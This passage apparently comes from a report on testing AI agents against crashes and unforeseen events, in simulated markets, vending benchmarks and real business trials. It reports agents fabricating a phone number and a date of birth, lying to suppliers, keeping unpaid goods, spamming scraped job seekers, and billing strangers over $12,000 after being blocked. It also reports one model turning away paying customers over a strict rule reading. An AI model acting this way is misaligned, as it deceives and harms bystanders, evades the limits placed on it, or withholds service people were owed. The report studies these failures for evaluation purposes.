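CrashGym's agent is outside the market. In a September study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) put hundreds of AI agents inside one and found that they could cause or deepen a crash. This risk has some urgency because the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by that month.

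Three language models were first asked to manage 300 shares in a range of situations. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often sold after a large fall if the position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. When a model sold, it usually sold all its shares.

Wang and Saxena then built a market of up to 800 agents that bought and sold as often as the models had. Each agent decides once every four minutes, at staggered times. The asset is always worth $100, and the market has no order book. A formula moves the price each second:

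price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

λ starts at $0.0004 but can rise fivefold when prices are volatile, as buyers and sellers become scarce. Other traders buy below $100 and sell above it.

A single agent that sells its 300 shares in a calm market moves the price by about 12 cents, so a test of one agent at a time would probably find nothing wrong. The danger comes from many agents selling within minutes of each other.

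In one scenario, an outside trader sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as US markets fell in the 2010 "flash crash". Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the average fall to 13.8%. Doubling their number made it 17.3%, and 800 of them made it 23.7%. It was 11.6% with 800 Gemini agents, and adding Luna agents did not deepen the fall.

In a second scenario, a slower sale of 120,000 shares lowered the price by only 2.6% without agents. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 94% of runs. It took more Gemini agents to produce a similar effect; with 800, the price fell that far in 92% of runs.

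The third shock is a false news report, which hardly moves the price by itself. All three models tended to sell in response. With 300 or more agents of any model, the price fell by at least 5% in every run. Three hundred agents hold 90,000 shares, fewer than the 120,000 the market absorbed in the second scenario, but each agent sells its whole position at once and all of them act within four minutes, too fast for buyers to keep up.

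### Limits, halts and pauses

Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgement. An order freeze stops the agents from trading for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. Position and loss limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. They also simulated the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks when a price stays at the edge of a 5% band around its recent average.

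The table shows the average deepest fall, in per cent, with DeepSeek agents.

| | False report | Slower sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no safeguards | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and limits together | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange pause never started after the false report because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average and the band fell along with the price. Loss limits helped less with the false report than with the other shocks because many agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze worked in all three cases but produced false alarms. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents set it off an average of 0.6 times, and 400 Gemini agents set it off an average of 2.4 times.

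A loss limit should stop an agent from trading rather than make it sell. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss order, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first automatic sales pushed other agents past their limits, just as CrashGym's forced sales can trigger more forced sales. This result is a good argument for testing in a market that reacts to agents' trades, because a stop-loss looks prudent when one agent is tested alone.

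The size of these effects depends on how alike the agents are and how many traders buy below $100. When 400 agents share the four-minute cycle, they crash the market after the false report in every run. When each agent decides at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crash it in 13% of runs, but 600 still crash it in 97%. With twice as many traders buying below $100, the slower sale causes a fall of only 2.2%, even with 400 DeepSeek agents.

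The models' behaviour is also uncertain because the simulation relies on just nine answers from each model in each situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the average fall in the 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between about 16% and 18%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the slower sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The finding that similar agents can amplify a fall is therefore more reliable than any estimate of exactly how many agents it takes to cause a crash.

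### Checking a market against stylised facts

A plant simulator has to conserve mass and energy, but markets have no comparable laws, so researchers compare simulated markets with statistical patterns that recur in real ones. Economists call these patterns stylised facts. For example, large price moves are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and volatile periods cluster together. *Get Real* (2019) reviews such patterns as tests of realism for simulated order books, and *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024) describes using them to design a simulator and to check it afterwards.

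Researchers sometimes accept a loose match between simulated and real markets. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) compares how price changes vary with trading volume in a simulated market and in real data. The fitted slope is 0.25 in the simulation and 0.11 in the real data, so doubling the volume goes with a price change about 19% larger in the simulation and 8% larger in the real market. The paper reports the pattern as reproduced because both curves flatten as volume grows.

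Pham, Ngo and colleagues make a more demanding comparison in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (November 2026). They collected 66 sudden falls of at least 3% in Bitcoin futures between 2020 and 2024. They summarised the trading around each fall and asked a small language model, Mistral-7B, how four types of trader would behave: trend followers, traders who buy after large falls, market makers and traders who trade at random. The model's answers set the traders' parameters before the simulation began, and the model was not used after that.

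They ran the market 500 times with these parameters and compared it with two alternatives, one with parameters drawn from broad ranges and one with values from earlier research.

| Pattern | Real data | Language-model values | Broad ranges | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the tails | 8,581.8 | 29.1 | 26.5 | 77.2 |
| Persistence of volatility | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Net buying before the crash | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
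| Net buying during the fall | −2.70 | −5.04 | −2.91 | −2.88 |
| Share of runs that crash | 5–40% (target) | 17.6% | 0.8% | 15.2% |

The language-model values and the values from earlier research both produced a plausible number of crashes, but the target range was wide. All three versions matched the persistence of volatility, including one that almost never crashed, so matching it is poor evidence that a simulator handles crashes well.

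The tails show how often extreme price moves occur, and their thickness is measured on a scale where a bell curve is zero. By this measure, the simulated tails were about 295 times thinner than the real ones. This exaggerates the problem, because the real data cover only periods around crashes, while the simulated data include calm runs. Pham and colleagues give several reasons why their market produces too few extremes. Its price moves in proportion to the balance of orders from 100 traders who act independently, so their decisions largely average out. The traders don't copy one another or switch strategies in a panic. The researchers had also rejected the language model's most extreme suggestions to keep the parameters sensible.

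An agent tested in such a market would see too few of the moves most likely to ruin it. Matching the stylised facts more closely would help, but those facts mostly describe how markets behaved without the agent. A simulator could reproduce all of them and still respond wrongly to an unusual intervention or to hundreds of new AI traders.

Lu and colleagues ask whether a realistic detail changes the best decision. In the full version of CrashGym, one trader mixes two strategies and gradually shifts towards whichever would have made more money. The simplified version keeps the mix fixed. In their exploratory study, a rule that picked the intervention with the higher complete laboratory score made the best choice in 47 of 48 cases with the simplified version and 46 with the full one. The extra detail seems unnecessary for that decision. But Lu and colleagues used the full simulator to determine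 the best choice, so the result can't show whether either version would identify the right intervention in a real market.

### Bank stress tests

Financial supervisors have long tested institutions against invented shocks. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how a hypothetical recession would affect large banks, and uses the results to help set how much capital they must hold. In the worst case in its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), share prices fall by about 58% in three quarters, house prices fall by 30% and unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%. The Federal Reserve also tests banks with large trading operations against a separate market shock, and tests some banks against the failure of their largest trading partner.

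According to *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, the 32 banks tested would together lose nearly $708 billion and still be able to lend. Their highest-quality capital would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% of their risk-weighted assets.

Supervisors aim for shocks that are severe but plausible, and they base the stress test on each bank's real loans and investments. CrashGym has nothing comparable. But the Federal Reserve sets the paths of share prices and unemployment in advance, so the test leaves out much of what simulated markets are meant to capture. In a dissent titled *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) points out that the test does not include contagion between large banks under stress at the same time, and wants cautious assumptions elsewhere to make up for this.

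Barr mainly objects to publishing the models and scenarios. Banks could buy risky assets that the published models treat as safe, or make temporary changes that improve only their test results. They could also neglect risks the test doesn't cover. In an earlier speech, described in *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, Barr compared full disclosure to handing out an exam in advance.

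Two other governors supported publication in statements on the same proposals. Waller (2025) expected it to make the process fairer and lead to better models. Miran (2025) argued that the test had been obscure from the start and had never faced the scrutiny that public comment would bring. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts five responses, so scrutiny has been modest so far.

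Banks had a chance to prepare for the 2026 test because the Federal Reserve published the proposed scenarios in October 2025 and used the banks' balance sheets from 31 December. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform. The smaller fall fits Barr's prediction but doesn't show that banks gamed the test. Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and the banks may have been stronger.

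In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to take public comment each year on stress test scenarios and major model changes (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). Under the new rules, the banks with the largest trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and only the worse result will count, according to 凤凰网's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), a Chinese news report. A bank would therefore gain little by preparing for only one of the shocks.

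SAIL-ON's organisers kept their changes secret, which made the results harder for outsiders to check. As a compromise, CrashGym suggests publishing how the shocks are generated and drawing new ones for each test. This stops an agent from memorising the answer to a particular crash, but developers could still train it on thousands of crashes from the same generator. A high score would then be weak evidence that the agent can handle a crash that spreads in some other way.

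## The case for trials in real businesses and services

A market simulator contains only the kinds of crash its builders programmed. In a real shop, suppliers, customers and payment services can cause problems nobody anticipated, and developers cannot rerun the same week a thousand times to prepare the agent. Supporters of field trials therefore think they give better evidence of how an agent will perform at work, even though field trials are slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

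### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers can raise a benchmark score without making the system more useful, because benchmark tasks are easy to train on. For example, a model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that sometimes declines to answer, but a doctor relying on the model that guesses may be worse off.

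They also argue that a sandbox leaves out much of what makes real work hard, such as vague requests and outside services that the project doesn't control. Some evidence from late 2026 fits this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

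A benchmark can also make an agent look worse than it is, because an agent that could do the job may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or a limit on how often it may use a website. A person can clear such obstacles in a single long trial, but doing so across hundreds of tasks is impractical. Evaluators can also spend more on a single trial than on each task in a benchmark. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had its agents build a compiler, it cost about $20,000, and few evaluators could afford to repeat that hundreds of times.

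Kapoor and colleagues want real-world trials to supplement benchmarks. Benchmarks give every research group the same target and allow fair comparisons between models. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved can still measure how cheaply and reliably they solve it.

### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to distinguish open-world evaluations from benchmarks, none of which is decisive on its own. The table applies these dimensions to the group's own App Store trial and to Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business.

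| Dimension | Typical open-world evaluation | App Store trial | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | Apple's real review process | Simulated sales and suppliers |
| Complexity and duration | Many linked steps, worth days or weeks of human effort | Ten days, mostly waiting | A simulated year |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | One app | One business, run several times per model |
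| Human intervention | Allowed for incidental obstacles | Five times | None |
| Method of evaluation | Close reading of the agent's logs | Logs, plus whether Apple published the app | Final bank balance |

Vending-Bench 2 is long and has only one task, but otherwise it looks like a benchmark.

### Publishing an app

In the App Store trial, the first of a planned series called CRUX, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get Apple to publish it. Kapoor and colleagues kept the app simple because they were more interested in the steps around the programming, including security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review.

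The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer for long periods. It had a virtual Mac and its own email and developer accounts. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team also did two practice runs, stopping each before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, fill in the forms and submit it. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, partly because the team had shortened the interval between checks from 30 minutes to five. Partway through the wait, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to sub-agents and kept shorter notes, and the hourly cost fell from $35 to $3.

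People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues count four of these as unavoidable, because Apple's rules or the team's own safeguards required a person, or because OpenClaw had crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could no longer find the login details the team had given it for its Apple developer account. After the team prompted it, the agent found a stored access key and used that instead.

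The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, which nobody noticed during the run. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it. Apple approved the app even though it also had a sound switch that did nothing and badly formatted screenshots. A grader that checked only whether the app was published would have missed all three faults.

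The trial only mildly tested how the agent copes with the unexpected. Apple raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to deal with a rejection. The closest thing to an equipment failure was the OpenClaw crash, which a person fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can achieve, so they remove obstacles unrelated to the skill they are testing. An evaluator testing how an agent handles failures would leave some of those obstacles in place.

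### What Kapoor and colleagues concede

Other researchers can't exactly reproduce a trial in a real business or service, and two groups running similar trials may get results that can't be compared. Results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents, so a few runs aren't enough to rank models. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but a customer would also want to know if it would fail nine times in ten.

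Judging the result of a trial takes experts and a lot of time. The logs of a long trial can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a reviewer may miss something important in them. When people help the agent, it is harder to tell how much the agent did by itself. The internet also changes, so a trial repeated a year later is no longer the same test.

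To reduce these problems, Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, do practice runs, record every intervention, report costs and publish the logs. They also recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag trouble as it happens. For example, agents in AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

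### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

Andon Labs, an AI startup, began with a simulated vending machine and then moved to real ones. It worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a small office shop run by Claude. Kapoor and colleagues report that the second phase fixed the failures of the first and made a weekly profit, although people could still talk the agent into giving away stock. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away everything in it.

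Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds problems to the simulator that were inspired by the real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait and switch. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. Field trials can be useful even if their scores are unreliable, because they reveal problems that simulator builders can then add deliberately.

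In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates and orders by email, and moves the goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses this payment more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

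The table gives the average year-end bank balance for some recent models and their profit, which is that balance minus the starting $500. The scores come from the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for the first and sixth rows, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November.

| Model | Balance after a simulated year | Profit |
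|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $15,984 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $15,015 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $13,928 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $10,682 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $10,037 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $9,128 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,735 |

Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that its customers and suppliers were part of a test, and it came only 12th on the full leaderboard. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained poorly.

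The balance depends on both ordinary business skill and how well the agent handles shocks. To calculate an adaptation gap, an evaluator would need matching runs in which no supplier closed or cheated. An agent can also behave badly and still earn a high balance. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had just closed, then claimed it had been paying prices that were each about 20% below the real ones. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Astra scored well, and Andon Labs never saw it lie, so a high balance doesn't require lying.

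### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that the company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an AI agent named Luna. Luna had a budget of $100,000 and a credit card. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, while human employees greeted customers and filled the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

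Problems soon arose without anyone injecting faults. Luna ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* adds that Luna forgot to schedule a worker one day and that its phone calls dropped out during an interview with a reporter.

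The candles and the missing worker were the agent's own mistakes, made under fairly normal conditions. They are good evidence about its ordinary competence, but little evidence of how it would respond to a burst pipe or a supplier's bankruptcy. The reporters who emptied the *Wall Street Journal*'s machine were a better test of that, because they violated most shops' assumption that customers expect to pay.

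Andon Market attracted a lot of attention when it opened. Its website mentions coverage by USA Today and NBC News and a front-page *New York Times* story. By September the attention had apparently faded. Slashdot's summary of a visit by the news site SFGate describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

The café in Stockholm followed a similar course. Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over the business. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. A simulated vending machine leaves out all of these tasks. Two weeks after the opening, business was booming, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But the café went on to lose about $6,000 while Mona ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

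Poor management by the models or fading novelty could explain both declines. People will visit a shop once because a computer runs it, and they may not come back however well it is managed. Andon Labs would need a similar shop with a human manager and the same publicity to separate the two explanations.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' next trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (published in December 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models had to think of the businesses themselves. Fable's included energy-code reports for builders, funeral programmes delivered the same day and a service called Santa Picked Up.

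*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial in which each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses opened on 30 November, ran for 77 hours and lost money.

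| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

As in the App Store trial, some of the more interesting events involved forms written for humans. Websites required a date of birth, which an AI agent doesn't have. Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to, on the grounds that it would be a false statement about identity. GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. It also filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that was supposed to run without human help. An evaluator could have put such a form into a simulator, but only after realising that it might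 cause trouble.

### Why the least active model came first

The ranking uses average profit, so an agent that did nothing would have made zero profit and beaten all 15 businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra came closest to doing nothing. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly. All three models would have scored zero under the rules of the power-grid competition, which gave zero to any agent that did no better than one that never acted.

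Doing nothing can be the right choice in a bad market, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's inaction came more from pessimism than from data. The choice was right for these 77 hours, although the model had learned little about its customers, and the same caution could have been a mistake in a longer trial.

Claude Fable 5.2 learned more but lost $1,013. Its five businesses took in $698, so they must have spent about $1,710. All of the sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover the spending, assuming the extra customers cost nothing to serve. This estimate gives some support to Andon Labs' conclusion that the best models are getting close to running a profitable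 business on their own, though it also assumes that the 4% figure applies to new businesses with no reputation.

The order of the models is uncertain too. Astra's business lost less than Fable's in 21 of the 25 possible pairings, but chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about one time in ten. The evidence for a difference between Fable and Gemini 4 Neon is weaker still. Kapoor and colleagues advised against ranking models on a few runs for this reason.

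### Comparing simulated and real profits

Claude Fable 5.2 turned $500 into $9,628 in the simulated year but lost an average of $203 per business in the real trial. This suggests that success in the simulator doesn't carry over to real business. However, the two tests also differed in almost every other way, so comparing them doesn't measure how much of the difference in results came from moving to real business.

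Much of the difference comes from duration. Fable's simulated profit of $9,128 works out at about $25 a day, or $80 in 77 hours. It probably earned less than that in its first 77 simulated hours, because it had to find suppliers and pay for stock before it could sell anything. A fairer comparison would use the simulated balance after three days, when the agent may well have had less than its starting $500.

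The type of business matters at least as much. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent gets a machine in a fixed spot, and the simulator generates customers with a formula. In the real trial, the agents had to invent a product and pay to promote it. Finding customers was probably the hardest part of the job, and Vending-Bench 2 largely leaves it out.

The store and the café are closer to the simulated shop, since they sell goods from a fixed place over months. But unlike the simulated shop, they pay wages, and both opened with free publicity. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran the café, is older than the models at the top of the leaderboard.

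The evaluators also couldn't hold conditions fixed. The 15 businesses opened just before Christmas, which probably helped a Santa service and may have made advertising more expensive for everyone. To measure the gap between simulated and real results properly, Andon Labs could simulate one business and run the real one for the same period with the same model, stock and budget.

### Rare shocks and harm to bystanders

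Serious failures are rare, so a short trial may not contain one. Suppose a business suffers a serious shock, such as losing its main supplier, once every 100 days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one shock in a trial of *t* days is

chance = 1 − e^(−t/100)

By this estimate, a business that runs for 77 hours, or 3.2 days, has about a 3% chance of meeting a shock. With 15 independent businesses, the chance that at least one is hit rises to 38%, but if any are hit, it is likely to be only one or two, which is too few to compare three models. A single business would have to run for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one shock, whereas an evaluator can start one in a simulator at any time.

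Evaluators could cause shocks deliberately, as Netflix's engineers do when they shut down live servers, but Netflix has other servers to take over. When a café's fridge fails, food spoils, customers go without lunch and a barista might lose a shift. Andon Labs already protects its San Francisco staff from the agent's ordinary mistakes. Fortune reports that the company itself employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection.

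Field trials can harm people even when the testers inject no faults. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone app. The agent gained five users, earned nothing and lost $447, and Bottleneck Labs accused it of lying and spamming in the headline. In its next trial, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The models made no sales and sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and emailed them so persistently that one complained in public.

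In the same trial, Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. A recovery score that counted only whether the agent got past the obstacle would have rewarded Qwen, because it lost its main way of reaching people and quickly found another.

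Make Me a Million-Bench's ban on contacting strangers should prevent most of this. The ban also makes the trial simpler than real business, where agents will meet people who never agreed to deal with them. Evaluators can safely cause some failures that affect only the agent, for instance by blocking its browser for an hour. To test how an agent handles a failed fridge or a missed payroll, they will usually need a simulator or a replay built from a real business's records.

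## What makes an edge case novel and realistic

Evaluators disagree about which shocks make good tests. The event should be new to the agent but also possible, because few people need an agent that can handle events that can't happen. These aims conflict because the best evidence that an event can happen is that it already has, and by then a language model's training data probably includes accounts of it.

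### Three definitions of novelty

If an event is novel when it violates an assumption, evaluators can create novel test cases by breaking the assumptions they know about. But most assumptions are unwritten, and people often discover one only when it fails.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, compare a new situation with the agent's experience instead. They start from a record of every state of the world the agent has been through, whether or not it remembers them. They then need a measure, D, of how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold, δ. A new state is novel if even the most similar past state differs from it by more than the threshold:

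smallest D(past state, new state) > δ

In an invented example, an agent runs a refrigerated warehouse and its record contains power cuts of one and two minutes. D is the difference in length, and the threshold is ten minutes. A five-minute cut is not novel because it is only three minutes longer than one in the record. A four-hour cut is novel because it differs from the closest match by 238 minutes. Once that cut is in the record, a 236-minute cut is not novel. D should also depend on the agent's task. For an agent that only answers email and runs in a data centre in another city, a sensible D would be zero for all these cuts, because they don't affect its work.

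Boult and colleagues also separate changes in the world from changes in what the agent observes. If the power fails in a room without sensors, they call the novelty "imperceptible". If a faulty meter shows a power cut that never happened, the novelty is "faux".

A novelty can make an agent's assumptions false without hurting its performance, so a false assumption isn't enough for a useful test. Boult and colleagues showed this with an agent that can't adapt and that balances the pole in CartPole by simulating each push before making it. Reasonable changes to gravity or the pole's length made the simulation wrong but didn't hurt the agent's performance. A sideways force on the cart did hurt it, because the force changed which push was best.

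In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. They object to definitions based on experience because two agents with different pasts would never face the same novelty, so the agents couldn't be compared on it. Their formal language describes an environment in two parts. The first covers its objects, actions and events, and an evaluator could change it by adding an event that cuts the power. The second covers how each run starts and how to score it, and an evaluator could change it by starting every run with the power off.

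The definitions differ on rare events. If the simulated warehouse has always had a 0.1% daily chance of a four-hour power cut, an agent that has worked there for 100 days has a 90% chance of never having seen one (0.999^100). When the power does fail, the event is new to the agent, but it isn't a novelty under Molineaux and colleagues' definition because the environment hasn't changed. The power cut makes an assumption false only if the agent or its builders had counted on constant power.

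Comparing environments is the best way for a benchmark to record what the evaluator changed, because other researchers can then reproduce the change. But this record doesn't show whether the change was new to the agent. Comparing the change with the agent's experience would show that, though nobody can list everything a language model has read. Evaluators of language-model agents therefore have to rely on assumptions about what is new to the agent, and check them against what the agent does.

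### One power cut, four cases

A power cut in the warehouse can be new to the agent, to its builders, to both or to neither.

| New to | Before the power cut |
|---|---|
| Neither | The builders trained the agent on power cuts |
| The agent only | The builders installed a generator but never told the agent about it or trained it on a power cut |
| The builders only | The builders assumed constant power, but the agent has learned from months of logs that storms interrupt it |
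| Both | The builders assumed constant power, and so does every plan the agent makes |

Tests with hidden changes, like those in SAIL-ON, are meant to fall in the bottom row. A failure is easier to fix when the event is new only to the agent, because the builders already know what to teach it.

Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, similarly distinguishes between everything that could happen, what the designer knows about, and what the system can represent. Narrow AI systems could represent little beyond their task. Dietterich thinks large language models can represent nearly everything their designers know about, although the models' knowledge may be unreliable.

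A language model has certainly read about power cuts, but a power cut can still be novel when it happens in a warehouse where the agent had assumed the power was on. Similarly, GPT-5.5 must have read about UTF-16 text, yet in one AGNI run it trusted a search that couldn't read that encoding.

### The objection from scripted surprises

A sceptic may say that a scripted surprise is never a true unknown, because somebody imagined and programmed it. Boult and colleagues argue formally that if a procedure builds novelties from defined worlds and a list of possible changes, the result is by definition a closed world. They conclude that any theory of novelty based on such a procedure must be incomplete.

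The usual reply is that the event only has to be new to the agent, just as an exam can test a student even though the examiner knows the answers. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind, in which one team wrote hidden changes to a three-dimensional CartPole and another built the agent. The agent's builders acknowledge that they anticipated particular classes of novelty, such as objects that move in unusual ways, but argue that the changes were still novel. The agent detected nearly all of the changes, apart from some "nuisance" cases that had little effect on its performance.

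An agent's response to an event it has never met is good evidence of how it handles that event. But the agent's test score doesn't show how well it handles unforeseen events in general, because the test contains only events its author could imagine. Suppose those events make up 80% of the surprises an agent will meet at work, and the agent copes with 90% of them. It will cope with between 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and 92% of all surprises, depending on how it handles the remaining 20%, which the test doesn't measure.

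The true figure is probably near the low end of the range. Test writers and agent builders often come from the same field and worry about the same things, so the agent is likely to be best prepared for the events in the test. Dietterich calls engineered systems "robust yet fragile" because designers protect them against known hazards, then cut cost and weight until a small unforeseen change can cause a failure.

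An evaluator could estimate the missing share from records of deployment. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method for estimating how often events of an unseen type will occur:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (events recorded)

If a company has logged 200 surprises, and 30 of them are each the only one of their type, about 15% (30/200) of its future surprises will be of a type missing from the log. The estimate assumes that conditions stay much the same and that someone can decide which surprises count as the same type. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the estimate to situations that have come up before, but too rarely for developers to rely on how the system handles them.

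Molineaux and colleagues propose generating changes at random to reduce the author's influence. Their language can produce an unlimited number of changes, including some that nobody has imagined. But the author still chooses the vocabulary, and a generator with no term for customers can't produce a customer who lies. Random generation will also produce many changes that could never happen, so evaluators need some standard of realism to filter them.

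### Five standards of realism

Evaluators use at least five standards to decide whether an event is realistic, and each one wrongly accepts some events and rejects others that belong in a test.

| An event is realistic if | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened | The failure of a type of pump that the plant no longer uses | COVID-19 on a chest X-ray, for a test written in 2018 |
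| It obeys the simulator's physics or market rules | Ten sound pumps failing independently in the same second | A worker propping open a valve, if the simulator has no workers |
| Its statistics match real data | Traffic with the right speeds and spacing in which two cars pass through each other | The 22.6% one-day fall in the Dow Jones index in October 1987, judged by the ten years before it |
| Experts or a model find it plausible | A vivid, detailed story of sabotage | Oil futures at minus $37 a barrel, judged before April 2020 |
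| Regulators call it foreseeable, or severe but plausible | A recession in which share prices ignore what the banks sell | A driver who climbs into the back seat while an assistance system steers |

Physical laws limit what can happen but not how often, so a simulator that conserves mass and energy will still allow absurdly unlikely coincidences. Matching the statistics of real data helps make frequencies realistic, but real data contain few extreme events. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) uses data from ordinary production cars, but a model fitted mostly to uneventful driving still has to extrapolate to the moments before a crash. A market simulator can match a stylised fact such as the persistence of volatility and still almost never produce a market crash.

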